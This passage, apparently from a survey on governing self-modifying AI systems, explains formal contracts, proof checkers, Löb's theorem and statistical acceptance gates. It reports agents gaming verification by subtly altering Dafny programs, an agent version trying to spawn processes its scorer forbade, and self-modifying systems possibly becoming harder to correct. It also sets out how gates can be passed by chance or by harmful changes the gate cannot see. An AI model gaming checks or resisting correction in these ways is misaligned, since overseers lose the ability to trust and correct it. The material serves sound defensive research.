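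| w = 0.55 × sin²(late) | Only with an axiom that sin² is between 0 and 1 | The function is harmless, but arithmetic alone can't prove it |

The language model's version is the most useful because its proof doesn't depend on how the model works. The proof still holds if somebody retrains or replaces the model.

The contract doesn't ensure that w is sensible. A version that chose w by the day of the week would pass. The contract also covers only this function. If the robot can rewrite the route formula too, it can add its old line about safety scores, leave w at 0.5, and take the fast route without breaking the contract.

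The function that picks the route therefore needs a contract of its own, such as "the chosen route has an original safety score of at least 0.8", with the scores stored in the fixed core. The robot could then use any formula, as long as the function ended by checking the chosen route's stored score and switching to the safest route if the score was too low. The contract also needs a precondition that at least one route scores at least 0.8. If a road closure leaves only the fast route, and that route scores below 0.8, no choice of route can meet the contract.

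### Contracts around a language model

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole agents. A language model called the planner writes an agent as a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program may call the same model or others. People provide a formal requirement for the agent, trusted checking functions, and a score to improve.

The planner may not call a model directly. It has to wrap each call in a contract and supply a fallback, which is an ordinary program with no model in it. Dafny's verifier must prove that the fallback meets the contract before the agent can use it. When the agent reaches a wrapped call, it does the following:

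1. It builds a prompt and gets an output from the model.
2. It checks the output against the contract. The planner can only write conditions that a computer can work out for particular values, so the check always gets an answer.
3. If the output passes, the call returns it.
4. If not, the agent adds the conditions that failed to the next prompt and tries again, up to five times in all.
5. After five failures, the call returns the fallback's output.

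Every output has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so it meets the contract. This is true whatever the model's parameters are. Retraining can change how often the agent needs the fallback, but it can't break the contract. The verifier then proves that the whole program meets the people's requirement, assuming nothing about the models except their contracts.

The planner writes the contracts for individual calls itself, but making one too weak or too strong wastes time without compromising safety. If a contract is too weak, the proof about the whole program fails, and if it is too strong, the planner won't find a fallback.

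One task was to recover a formula from noisy data. The researchers knew that the true formula gives at least x^0.8 when x is between 0 and 1, and at least √x when x is above 1. The planner first tried ax + b, with a and b between 0 and 1, but the verifier rejected this because a and b could both be 0. The planner then tried a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. Below 1, a smaller power gives a larger number, so x^d is at least x^0.8. Above 1, x^d is at least x^0.5, which is √x. Multiplying by a can't make either smaller, because a is at least 1. Every permitted setting therefore meets the requirement, so training could search for the best one without further restrictions. It settled on a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula, √(1.23x).

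The other tasks were adding annotations to programs so that Dafny could verify them (HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench), customer service under company policies, and turning word problems into algebra. The agents that SEVerA produced never broke a requirement on the test data. They also did better at the tasks:

| Task | Model alone: violations | Model alone: success | Best earlier method: success | SEVerA: success |
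|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 8.1% | 73.7% | 86.9% | 97.0% |
| DafnyBench | 10.3% | 68.7% | 81.6% | 89.1% |
| Customer service, retail | 76.3% | 11.3% | 42.2% | 53.6% |
| Customer service, airline | 68.4% | 13.2% | 39.4% | 52.6% |
| Word problems | 10.6% | 38.3% | 44.7% | 66.0% |

The theorem predicts no violations, so finding none mainly confirms that its assumptions held. The improvement in success is more surprising, since safety requirements often make a system worse at its job. Banerjee and colleagues think the requirements rule out shortcuts, so the planner spends its attempts on strategies that work. When they ran the same search without the requirements, it did worse on both the Dafny and the customer service tasks. Some of the test sets are small, though. The airline test has about 40 conversations, and the gap between SEVerA and the best earlier method is about five of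 them.

The word problems included the most direct test of whether the guarantee still holds after the model changes. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%, and there were still no contract violations. But the contract required only that each answer be a well-formed expression, so the answers that were wrong, about a third of them, did not violate it.

Banerjee and colleagues assume that the trusted functions do what their contracts state, that the program translating Dafny into Python is correct, and that the axioms are true. Such assumptions are easy to get slightly wrong. One axiom, as printed, is that for any x up to 1, a higher power of x is never larger than a lower one. This holds between 0 and 1 but not for negative numbers, since (−1)² is 1 and (−1)¹ is −1. Their example never uses a negative x, so the error is harmless there. But a false axiom may let a bad program through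 with a valid proof, and a planner that keeps trying until something verifies is quite likely to find such a program. People should review the axioms as carefully as the checker, and keep both in the fixed core.

### Checking the answers but not the agent

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proves theorems in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The agent can rewrite its prompts, its tools, its workflow and its procedure for making changes. Lean checks only the theorems that the agent claims to have proved, and nobody proves anything about the new code.

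A fixed program scores the agent. It ignores the agent's own report, attaches the agent's proof to the original theorem, and checks the result with a trusted copy of Lean. It rejects commands that make Lean skip a step and any command that might substitute an easier theorem. The agent's code runs in separate processes on a copy of the files. One version of the agent tried to start extra processes, which the fixed program doesn't allow, so its successor had to stop doing this.

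The first agent made a single attempt at each theorem and solved 12.7% of 244 competition problems that played no part in selection. Over 15 generations, the training problems got harder as the agents improved, and the best agent reached 45.1% with the same underlying model. In a second run, where the training problems stayed the same, the best agent reached 32.0%. The comparison is rather loose, because Li and colleagues did each run once, and they tried nine agents from the first run on the 244 problems but only two from the second. (An agent that people designed by hand, using a different model, has solved 99.2% of these problems.)

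Lean ensured that every success was real, but not that a new version of the agent performed well. The agent tested from the ninth generation solved 11.9% of the problems, slightly fewer than the first agent. This approach also requires answers that can include a checkable proof, which is possible for a theorem but not for a parcel delivery.

The successful agents came to rely partly on a command called native_decide. Lean normally checks each step of a proof with a small core program. With native_decide, it compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the result, so the proof also depends on the compiler being correct. Li and colleagues report no false theorems from this, but a system under pressure to get proofs accepted will tend to use whatever the checker allows, including the parts that people have examined least. An assessor should decide beforehand which commands to allow.

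### Löb's theorem

So far, people have decided to trust the checker, and the system hasn't had to evaluate it. That changes if the system has to decide for itself whether to trust a successor.

Let T be a formal theory, a set of axioms and rules that can at least do arithmetic. Such a theory can express statements about its own proofs by encoding them as numbers. Write □P for "T proves P". It would be convenient if T could prove □P → P for every statement P, meaning that whatever T proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can't, unless it proves everything:

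If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In other words, T can vouch for its own proofs of P only if it can already prove P. The proof takes four steps:

1. Gödel's methods produce a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P.
2. If T proves L, it proves □L → P. It also proves □L, because it can check its own proof of L. So it proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, which means that it proves □L → □P.
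3. By assumption T proves □P → P, so it also proves □L → P.
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore □L. Together with step 3, this gives P.

If P is the statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T is consistent. A consistent theory can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013 how Löb's theorem limits self-modifying agents. Their example is an agent that acts only when it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe. The agent is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe. To approve the successor, it must infer "b is safe" from "T proves that b is safe", even for actions it has never considered. By Löb's theorem, T allows this inference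 only for actions that T can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that every action its successor might take is safe, which removes most of the benefit of building a successor that can work things out for itself.

The agent could approve a successor that uses a theory T if the agent itself used a stronger theory, consisting of T and an axiom that whatever T proves is true. But that successor could approve only a successor with a weaker theory still, and each later rewrite would weaken the theory again. An agent that started with 100 layers of such axioms would have to stop after 100 rewrites. Hope, the Ouroboros agent, has already made more than 1,000.

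A fixed external checker avoids much of this problem. No version of the system has to prove that its successor reasons correctly, because the successor's proofs will go to the same checker. The checker only has to confirm that a particular piece of code meets its contract, and T can often prove that without proving its own soundness. People accept T's axioms for reasons outside T, as mathematicians do.

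A system with a fixed checker can't replace the checker or adopt a stronger theory, even when that would be an improvement, so people have to make those changes. The problem also returns if code that has passed the gate builds or instructs another agent whose actions don't go through the gate. The Gödel machine can't use this solution because it has no fixed checker. To adopt a new proof searcher, it must prove that the new searcher's future decisions are worth having. Schmidhuber points out that any proof that a rewrite is worthwhile also covers all the later rewrites it leads to, but Löb's theorem is a reason to doubt that the machine will find many such proofs.

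### What a proof costs now

Necula's doubts about large programs were reasonable in 1997, when people had to supply most of the ideas in a proof. Language models can now supply many of them. In the HumanEvalDafny experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote annotations that let Dafny verify 97.0% of the programs. The rate fell to 88.8% when Banerjee and colleagues did not tell the model which conditions it had failed. With that feedback, the process took 18.2 seconds per program, including failed attempts and the verifier's work, compared with 9.8 seconds for the model alone. On DafnyBench, the times were 25.6 and 10.3 seconds.

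The planner also had to find a program and prove that it met the requirement. It always did so within ten attempts on the Dafny, customer service and word-problem tasks, but it failed on two of the 35 formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

Where a proof is possible, it can now take much less time than testing. Running 3,000 one-minute trials takes 50 hours. In that time, a system could attempt about 7,000 proofs at 25.6 seconds each, and each valid proof would cover every input that satisfies its precondition. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, because the benchmark programs are short and already come with a formal specification. Even so, an assessor has less reason than before to accept a developer's claim that proving a simple property of governing code would take too long.

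### Deciding what to prove

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help if the requirement being proved is wrong. In the Dafny tasks, for example, a model required only to produce a program that verifies can change the original into one that is easier to verify. Banerjee and colleagues report that agents did this by subtly altering things such as the starting values of variables, and that earlier checks that compared the programs' text missed the changes. On HumanEvalDafny, 76.8% of the outputs from the model alone verified, but only 73.7% verified and left the original program intact. The proofs of the altered programs were still valid. The researchers fixed the problem by also requiring the program to stay the same apart from its annotations, and by comparing the programs' structure.

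They could state that requirement exactly because everything it mentions is inside the computer. Requirements about the outside world need assumptions about it. Schmidhuber argues that people can always write such assumptions as axioms, since otherwise nobody could write scientific papers about them. He may be right, but the assumptions could still be false.

Suppose the delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second and takes one second to stop, covering 1 metre as it brakes. Its makers want to prove that it will never be moving when it touches somebody. They assume that people walk at no more than 2 metres per second, so a person could come 2 metres closer while the robot stops. They therefore require it to brake whenever anyone is within 3 metres. The proof is easy and would cover every route formula and every weight. But if a child runs towards the robot at 4 metres per second, the robot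 brakes at 3 metres as required and is still moving at about 0.9 metres per second when they collide.

The makers could assume a top speed of 10 metres per second instead, which is close to a world-class sprint. The robot would then have to brake whenever anyone was within 11 metres, so it would hardly move on a busy pavement. A better prover can work out the consequences of either assumption in seconds, but people have to decide which risk to accept.

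The difficulty is even greater for data weights. A proof can show that any new set of weights for the medical scan detector gives the doctors' corrections at least their minimum weight, but not that a detector trained with those weights will flag 95% of the sick patients, because nobody has a formal description of what the disease looks like in a scan. Somebody has to train the detector and run it on the sealed set of scans to find that out.

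## Testing each change before accepting it

Testing a new detector once on a held-out set of scans gives a fair estimate of how many sick patients it will miss. A system that changes itself every night needs a new estimate after each change. If it reuses the same scans and always keeps the version with the best score, the scores gradually become less reliable.

In many acceptance gates, fixed code runs the old and new versions on problems that the system can't read, keeps the version with the higher score, and does the same for the next change. Because this procedure is statistical, it can go wrong even when nobody cheats and the code has no bugs.

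### SELFWRITE

A good example is SELFWRITE, the method from November 2026 that Zhang and Li used to let a language model edit its own parameters. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Each generation goes like this:

1. The current model answers 500 new practice problems, four times each. It can read all these answers, including its reasoning.
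2. In eight separate sessions, the model studies its parameters and writes a program that edits them. For example, a program might find how the activity in one layer differs between right and wrong answers, then remove that difference from the layer.
3. Fixed code runs each of the eight edited models on the 500 gate problems, four times each, and compares the scores with the current model's.
4. The edited model with the largest gain replaces the current one, as long as the gain is above zero. Otherwise the current model stays.

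The parameters are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices, and the code limits how much an edit can change each one. An edit can change a matrix along at most 64 independent directions (the edit's rank), and the change can be at most a tenth of the matrix's size, by a standard measure. The size limit resets each generation, so four accepted edits could together change a matrix by up to 46% of its original size. These limits also don't measure an edit's effect on behaviour, which can be large even when the edit is small.

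The gate accepted an edit in four of the five generations:

| Generation | Gate score | Gain in points | Extra correct answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.95% | | |
| 1 | 75.15% | 1.20 | 24 |
| 2 | 75.65% | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 75.75% | 0.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 76.45% | 0.70 | 14 |
| 5 | 76.45% | 0.00 | 0 |

Zhang and Li also set aside 500 test problems that they did not use to choose edits. The model attempted each one four times, and its score rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, which is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The share of problems it solved at least once rose from 82.6% to 84.8%.

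### Picking the luckiest candidate

The third-generation model replaced its predecessor because it got two more answers right out of 2,000. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model's score can easily change by more than two answers from one run to the next.

Choosing the best of eight edits makes this worse. Suppose all eight edits in a generation are useless, leaving the model exactly as good as before, and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point (an assumed figure, but reasonable for 2,000 answers). On average, four edits will appear to help, and the best will appear to gain about 1.4 points, which is more than SELFWRITE recorded in any generation. At least one will appear to help 99.6% of the time, so the gate will almost always accept a useless edit.

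Later generations are a little less likely to accept a useless edit by luck. The scores in the table add up exactly, so each winner's score apparently became the one the next candidates had to beat, and a lucky score is hard to beat. But five generations produce up to 40 candidates, and under the same assumption the best of 40 useless edits would appear to gain about 2.2 points, close to the measured total gain of 2.5. The gate scores alone are therefore weak evidence that the model improved at all.

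The test problems are better evidence because nobody selected edits for doing well on them. The gain there was 1.45 points, smaller than on the gate, as we would expect if some edits had passed the gate partly by luck. If this gain also has a standard error of 1 point, useless edits would do at least as well about 7% of the time. SELFWRITE probably improved the model, but a gain of this size in one run isn't conclusive.

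### How a test set wears out

A version's score on hidden problems is a fair estimate only if those problems had no influence on that version. Once a gate keeps a version because it did well on 500 hidden problems, the version depends on those problems, and its score on them will tend to be too high. Every later version starts from this one, so it depends on those problems too.

A system can raise its test score without improving, even if it can't see the problems. Suppose a program takes a quiz of 100 yes-or-no questions that it can't read. It answers "yes" to all of them and receives its score. It then changes its first answer, resubmits the quiz, and keeps the change only if the score goes up. After doing this for each answer, it has a perfect score, but it has learned nothing about the subject and would do no better than before on a new quiz.

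SELFWRITE's model can't aim an edit at a particular gate problem, so its gate set loses its value as a test much more slowly. However, later sessions receive the best earlier programs, the gain of every earlier candidate, and the ID numbers of the problems each candidate fixed or broke. If some kind of edit happens to suit the 500 gate problems, later sessions will probably try more edits like it.

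Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested a simple "greedy" gate on agents that edited their own harnesses over 30 rounds, using three sets of problems and two language models. The gate accepted any change that scored higher on a sample from 200 validation problems. On average, 45.6% of the changes it accepted were not improvements. The highest figure was 64.7%, for one of the models on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agents still improved a great deal overall because the good changes had larger effects than the bad ones, but they tended to lose some of their early gains later.

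An assessor should therefore ask how many candidates a system has tried on a test set, including the ones it rejected, because the winner's score can't be interpreted without that number. Assuming the same 1-point error, the best of 1,000 useless candidates would appear to gain about 3.2 points.

### Keeping some problems for a final check

The most direct remedy is to use new problems for every test. A program can generate as many arithmetic problems as needed, but new test cases for medical scans are expensive because each one needs a patient with a known diagnosis.

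A less demanding option is to let the system experiment on one set of problems and reserve another for a single final check. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* with a language model that carries out household tasks in a text simulation. During "nights" between periods of work, the model edits its own parameters, much as in SELFWRITE. It can compare an edited copy with the current version on practice tasks, and the software labels any difference within two standard errors as noise. If an edit looks good, the model can request one confirmation on 256 tasks that it hasn't been able to practise on that night.

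In four nights, the model kept one edit. It had found that many of its replies hit the length limit before it chose an action, which wasted a step. The edit cut the share of wasted steps by 6.3 percentage points on the reserved tasks and by 6.4 points on a separate set used only for evaluation, so the estimate from the reserved tasks was accurate. The model also completed 45.2% of the evaluation tasks, up from 41.6%. On the fourth night, another edit seemed to raise the completion rate in practice, but the gain disappeared on the reserved tasks and the model withdrew the edit.

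The reserve also becomes less reliable as a test with repeated use, though more slowly. The tests on two of the four nights drew on the same pool of 300 reserve tasks. Another problem is that the model itself applied the rule, deciding whether to keep the edit after seeing the confirmation. Its decision was sensible, but the fixed core should make that decision, especially if the model can later edit whatever makes its judgment sensible.

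The rule was to keep an edit that clearly reduced the targeted fault, unless the completion rate had clearly fallen. This allows small, uncertain losses, which can add up. If each of ten changes lowers the completion rate by half a point, the rate ends up five points lower without any change failing its test. As Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, researchers who study updates to medical software call this bio-creep. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor would help to catch it.

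### A margin and a cap on capacity

Another approach is to accept a change only if the gain is too large to be luck, even after many uses of the same problems. The required gain depends on how many different versions the system could produce. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calculates it for systems that sort examples into two classes, such as scans to flag and scans to pass.

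Their result uses the capacity, or VC dimension, of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a detector might flag every scan in which a particular reading is above a threshold. For one scan, the right threshold can produce either label. For two scans with different readings, no threshold can flag the lower one and pass the higher one, so the capacity is 1. If the detector instead uses the sign of a polynomial of degree d in that reading, the capacity is d + 1. A system that keeps raising the degree can eventually fit any labels, including random ones.

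A family is learnable, in the sense used here, if some method can get as close as we like to its best member, with as high a probability as we like, given enough examples. The number of examples needed must not depend on where the data come from. Now let G contain every classifier that the system could ever reach through its own changes. The theorem is:

G is learnable if and only if its capacity is at most some finite number K.

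The cap has to apply to G as a whole. If a system considers one fixed classifier at a time, each family contains a single classifier and has a capacity of 0, but the capacity of G is infinite if the system can eventually reach every possible classifier.

The theorem also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from an unchanging source, and that the training and validation examples are independent of each other. It covers how much data is needed but not computing time. Wang and colleagues mostly analyse one kind of self-modification at a time, so a system that changes several parts at once needs a cap on all the combinations it can reach.

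They propose a gate with two parts. First choose a family with capacity at most K, before looking at the validation data. Then accept a change only if

- the new version's validation error is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ, and
- the new version comes from a set of classifiers that lies entirely within the chosen family.

Here τ is the real improvement we want from each change, and ε is the most by which any classifier in the family is likely to be mismeasured. The margin includes ε twice because the old version may have been unlucky and the new one lucky. With n validation examples and a probability δ of exceeding the bound,

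ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

up to a constant factor. Because ε covers every classifier in the family at once, the system can reuse the same validation set as often as it likes, provided that nobody uses that set to choose the family, the cap or the margin. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. The final classifier is also close to the best available in its own class, assuming that training always finds the classifier with the lowest training error.

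This also limits the number of accepted changes. If the true error starts at 26%, the best classifier in the family has an error of 16%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the gate can accept at most ten changes.

The problem with this test is its large margin. If the constant factor is 1, with K = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 validation examples, ε is about 3.6 points, so a change would have to gain at least 7.2 points, plus τ. Reducing ε to 1 point would take about 130,000 examples, even for a very simple family.

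The two-part gate is impractical for a whole language model. Storing 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 432 billion bits, and the family of models those bits can describe has a capacity of at most 432 billion. This satisfies the theorem's condition, but a gate that used this figure as its cap would need more than 432 billion test problems before ε fell below 100%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often do much better than such worst-case bounds suggest. For models of this size, the gate is mainly useful for showing why a few hundred reused problems can't provide this kind of guarantee. It could work well for a small piece of governing code, such as a formula with five adjustable numbers.

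### Checking the results as they arrive

An ordinary statistical test keeps its stated 5% error rate only if the tester decides in advance when to look at the results. Looking early and stopping once the new version is clearly ahead saves money, but it raises the error rate. A tester who checks after every problem and stops at the first pass will eventually accept even a change that makes no difference.

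An anytime-valid test allows for this, and one way to build one is to bet on the new version. The tester starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fifth of the current amount on the new version for each problem. The tester multiplies the money by 1.2 if only the new version gets the problem right, multiplies it by 0.8 if only the old version does, and leaves it unchanged if they do equally well.

If the new version is no better than the old one, wins are no more likely than losses, so the money isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the money ever reaching 40 is then at most 1 in 40. The gate can therefore accept the change as soon as the money reaches 40, with at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a change that doesn't help, however often anyone checks the total.

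The new version could bring the money to 40 by winning 21 times in a row. With 60 wins and 30 losses, the money would reach about 70. With 45 wins and 45 losses, it would fall to 0.16. The test assumes that each problem is a fair draw and that neither version changes during the test. The size of each bet must depend only on earlier results.

### An error budget

A low error rate for each change isn't enough, because small risks add up over many changes, as with the 1,000 rewrites that each carried a 0.1% risk. One solution is to set a total and give each change a share of it. To keep the total at or below 0.05, the gate can allow the k-th change an error rate of

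0.05 / (k(k + 1))

This works because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). In the sum, each term cancels part of the next, so the total after n changes is 0.05 × n/(n + 1), which is always less than 0.05. Whether or not the changes are independent, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. The chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement therefore stays below 5%, however long the system runs.

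| Change tested | Allowed error rate | Total so far | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 2.5% | 21 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 3.33% | 27 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.55% | 43 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 68 |
| 1,085th | 0.000004% | 4.995% | 94 |

The last column uses the betting test above. The last row matches the number of changes that Hope, the Ouroboros agent, made to its own code. With this budget, the last change would have needed a winning streak about four and a half times as long as the first change's, a surprisingly small increase for a guarantee that covers all of them.

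Wu and colleagues use this schedule and state its conditions. The gate must fix the candidate and its allowed error rate before it receives any confirmation results. Every test counts, including failed and interrupted ones, and restarting the software must not reset the count. The system must also be unable to change the test, the data or the budget record. If it could reset k to 1, it could repeatedly obtain another 2.5% error allowance.

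In a demonstration on an image classifier, the first proposed change raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 random draws from the confirmation images, and the gate accepted it. The second change had scored 0.4 points higher than the current version during development. On the confirmation images, it corrected 401 of the current version's errors but introduced 405 new ones, and the gate rejected it. A greedy gate using the development score would have accepted it.

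### Sengupta's certificates

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines early checking with an error budget in a coding agent called SEA. Each certificate records the software's decision about a change, the evidence for that decision and how much of the error budget it used. Auditors can use these records to review a run afterwards, but a certificate doesn't mean that an authority has approved the change.

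In SEA, the language model stays frozen and the agent proposes changes to its harness. A gate tests each change by running the old and new harnesses on the same tasks with the same random seeds. It calculates a confidence sequence instead of a betting score. A confidence sequence is a range for the true average gain that stays valid however many times the results are checked. The gate takes the bottom of this range and subtracts a correction for how far the change has shifted the distribution of scores. It accepts the change if the result is above a small negative tolerance and otherwise keeps the old harness.

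The budget is similar to the one above, with an allowed error rate for the k-th change of

total / (3.39 × k × (ln(k + 1))²)

The constant 3.39 makes the shares add up to the total. Sengupta points out that the more obvious choice of 2 would use about 1.69 times the budget. An assessor should check this sum, because software with the wrong constant would run normally but give a false guarantee.

Sengupta tested the agent on 52 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. With the full set of methods, one model solved 34 problems, against 29 in a control run with the methods switched off. A second model solved 28, against 24. But these runs did not use the gate for harness changes, because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes for the other scheduled methods combined.

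In a separate run with only that gate switched on, the agent solved 36 problems, the best result. The gate had accepted no changes, so the agent was effectively repeating the control run, and the seven problems it gained over the control came from chance. The other results are therefore hard to interpret, since chance could also add four or five problems. Sengupta acknowledges that each result comes from a single run.

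The experiment shows that the gate can run and reject changes, but not whether it can distinguish good changes from bad ones, since it never accepted any. The lack of acceptances isn't very surprising, because Sengupta's formula gives a margin of error of about 45 percentage points for 52 tasks, at an error rate of 5% and with the most cautious assumption about how much scores vary.

Each statistical method has its own proof, but Sengupta does not prove that the methods still work together when the agent produces its own proposals and affects its own tasks. The correction for shifted scores also depends on a number that people have to choose, and no method can reliably estimate it while the system runs.

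### What strict gates cost

An assessor also needs to know how many good changes a gate accepts, because a gate that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance. Wu and colleagues calculated this for a change that does better than the current version on 55% of problems and worse on 45%. With up to 512 problems, their test would accept the change 28.7% of the time at an error rate of 5%. At the lower error rate allowed for the tenth change, their test would accept it only 4.6% of the time, and no possible test could accept it more than 14.6% of the time. Using more problems would help, but if the amount of evidence for each test stays fixed, the shrinking error budget will usually stop improvement.

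They also ran 2,000 simulations in which a program adjusted the settings of a numerical method 40 times. A gate that used only eight problems accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement in 76.5% of the runs. With the error budget, this never happened, and the final settings solved slightly more problems (77.7% against 75.8%), but testing took 8.9 times as many evaluations. A gate that used a 5% error rate for every change, with no overall budget, also made no false acceptances and needed slightly fewer evaluations. In this case, the careful test was enough to prevent false acceptances, and the budget added only a guarantee.

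The difference was much starker in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. They tried two gates based on an earlier version of Wu and colleagues' method, each with 200 validation problems and 900 rounds in all. Both gates were extremely reliable, but one accepted no changes and the other accepted only three, which made them almost useless.

Gao and colleagues propose a gate called TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, instead of the chance of ever accepting one. Each acceptance allows some more room for later errors. The gate uses a betting test and corrects for reuse by requiring more evidence from problems that earlier rounds have used. On average, 2.8% of the changes it accepted were not improvements, compared with 45.6% for the greedy gate. It accepted about one in seven of the genuine improvements, while the greedy gate accepted about half. Agents with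 TRUST still gained slightly more overall (24.8 points against 23.6) because they lost less to bad changes.

These results are much better than TRUST guarantees. With the settings used, it guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes will make the score worse by 10 points or more. Even that assumes that reusing a problem from an earlier round makes a bad change look better on that problem by no more than about 2 points on average. Gao and colleagues don't have a way to work out the right limit from data.

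A limit on the share of bad changes seems reasonable when each does little damage and people can undo it, as with a tool that suggests search terms. The stricter budget is worth the extra testing for the scan detector, because one bad version could miss hundreds of patients before anyone noticed.

### Changes that make later correction harder

A gate of this kind compares what two versions can do now, but it doesn't test how well they will respond to later correction. This matters because corrections can lose their effect while performance stays good, a danger described in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, by the same three researchers who proposed the two-part gate.

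The researchers describe other ways a system could become harder to correct besides giving corrections a low weight. It might drop an internal distinction that doesn't help its score but that people would need to explain a mistake to it. It might also change how it judges edits, so that it rejects any that would make it easier to correct. This can happen without any intent to resist people, because if corrections tend to lower the score, a process that selects for high scores will favour versions that respond to them less.

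There is little direct evidence. In a small synthetic experiment, the researchers trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and another past it. Both were about 92% accurate. They then gave both classifiers the same corrections and tested them on similar cases. Accuracy on these cases rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first classifier and 0.44 for the second, a gain 11.8% smaller when calculated from the unrounded figures. But the results varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points, several times that difference. The experiment also used ordinary training with no self-modification, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show that self-modifying systems behave this way.

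Still, the proposed test is sensible and takes little effort. Before accepting a new version, the gate copies both it and the old version. It trains both copies on the same corrections, then tests them on similar cases that weren't in the training. Suppose both versions of the scan detector catch 60% of a rare kind of tumour. After 100 corrected examples, the old version catches 80% and the new one 65%. An ordinary gate would score the two versions equally, but this one would reject the new version. The corrections have to vary, because a system could learn to respond well to one familiar set and ignore all others.

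### What these gates do not cover

All these gates compare average scores, and an average can improve even when a change makes a catastrophic failure possible. Suppose a new route formula makes the delivery robot's trips better on average, but once in 100,000 trips the robot drives into a crowd. A test of 2,000 trips has only a 2% chance of including such a trip. Even if it does, the average may still favour the new formula. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses of this kind. Showing that a failure is rare takes a very long run of trials without one, as with the vehicle that needed some 340 years of driving. It is usually better to rule the failure out with a proof or a fixed limit.

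The gate also can't detect changes that its score doesn't measure. SELFWRITE's gate contains only mathematics problems, so it could accept an edit that damages the model's French or its willingness to refuse dangerous requests. Some harmful changes even raise the score. Adding a test for each ability that people care about helps, but every extra test needs its own share of the error budget.

The guarantees apply only while the problems in the test resemble the ones in use. Wu and colleagues warn that dividing time into periods, each with its own budget, doesn't solve this, because a fresh budget doesn't make old problems representative. If the robot's gate tests formulas on trips recorded in summer, a new formula can pass with 99.99% confidence and still perform worse than the old one on ice.

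## How harmful changes pass the tests

Suppose the delivery robot's gate tests two new route formulas on a million simulated trips, and records only how long each trip takes and whether there is an accident. Both formulas produce the same time on every trip and no accidents. But one keeps the robot on the road, while the other sends it through a playground, where children have to jump out of the way. The gate receives the same data for both, so it has to accept both or reject both, however many trips it simulates.

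Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, call such changes verifier-equivalent. Let r(u) stand for everything the gate receives about a change u, and let g be the rule that turns this evidence into a decision. Then for any two changes u and v,

if r(u) = r(v), then g(r(u)) = g(r(v))

This is true of every rule g, so the gate can't separate the two changes without different evidence, even with a higher pass mark, a wider margin or a stricter error budget.

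### Comparing two runs

Conveyor Belt Sushi, for example, is a small grid world for testing whether an agent causes needless side effects. The agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi nearby, but the gate receives only the task reward and the number of steps. Duan and colleagues ran every program in a limited set and found four that each earned a reward of 50 in five steps. On a separate safety score, two of the four got 50 and the other two got 0. Four of the six grid worlds they tried contained groups of programs like this, with the same reward and number of steps but different safety scores.

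The simplest remedy is to add the missing measurement. If the gate also received a count of displaced dishes, it could separate the safe programs from the harmful ones immediately. DoppelVet deals with harms that nobody thought to count:

1. It generates alternatives to the proposed change and runs them all on the same tasks from the same starting state. It keeps only those that give the gate exactly the same evidence as the proposal.
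2. From these, it picks the alternative whose visible behaviour differs most from the proposal's.
3. A language model reads both runs and scores how risky the proposal is compared with the alternative. It does this twice, with the runs in opposite orders, because such models can favour whichever run they read first.
4. If the average risk score is low, the change goes in. If it is high, DoppelVet rejects the change. If the scores are unclear, or no alternative behaves differently, it abstains and the system stays as it was.

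Harm is easier to recognize when it was avoidable. A model that reads only the run through the playground might mistake the route for normal driving, but the route looks reckless when compared with a run that stayed on the road and took no longer.

Duan and colleagues measured the benefit with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful change gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They tried nine language models, first with the proposal's run alone and then with both runs. The tool tasks involved customer service for a shop and an airline.

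| Model | Grid tasks, one run | Grid tasks, two runs | Tool tasks, one run | Tool tasks, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.493 | 0.925 | 0.674 | 0.855 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.752 | 0.940 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.937 |
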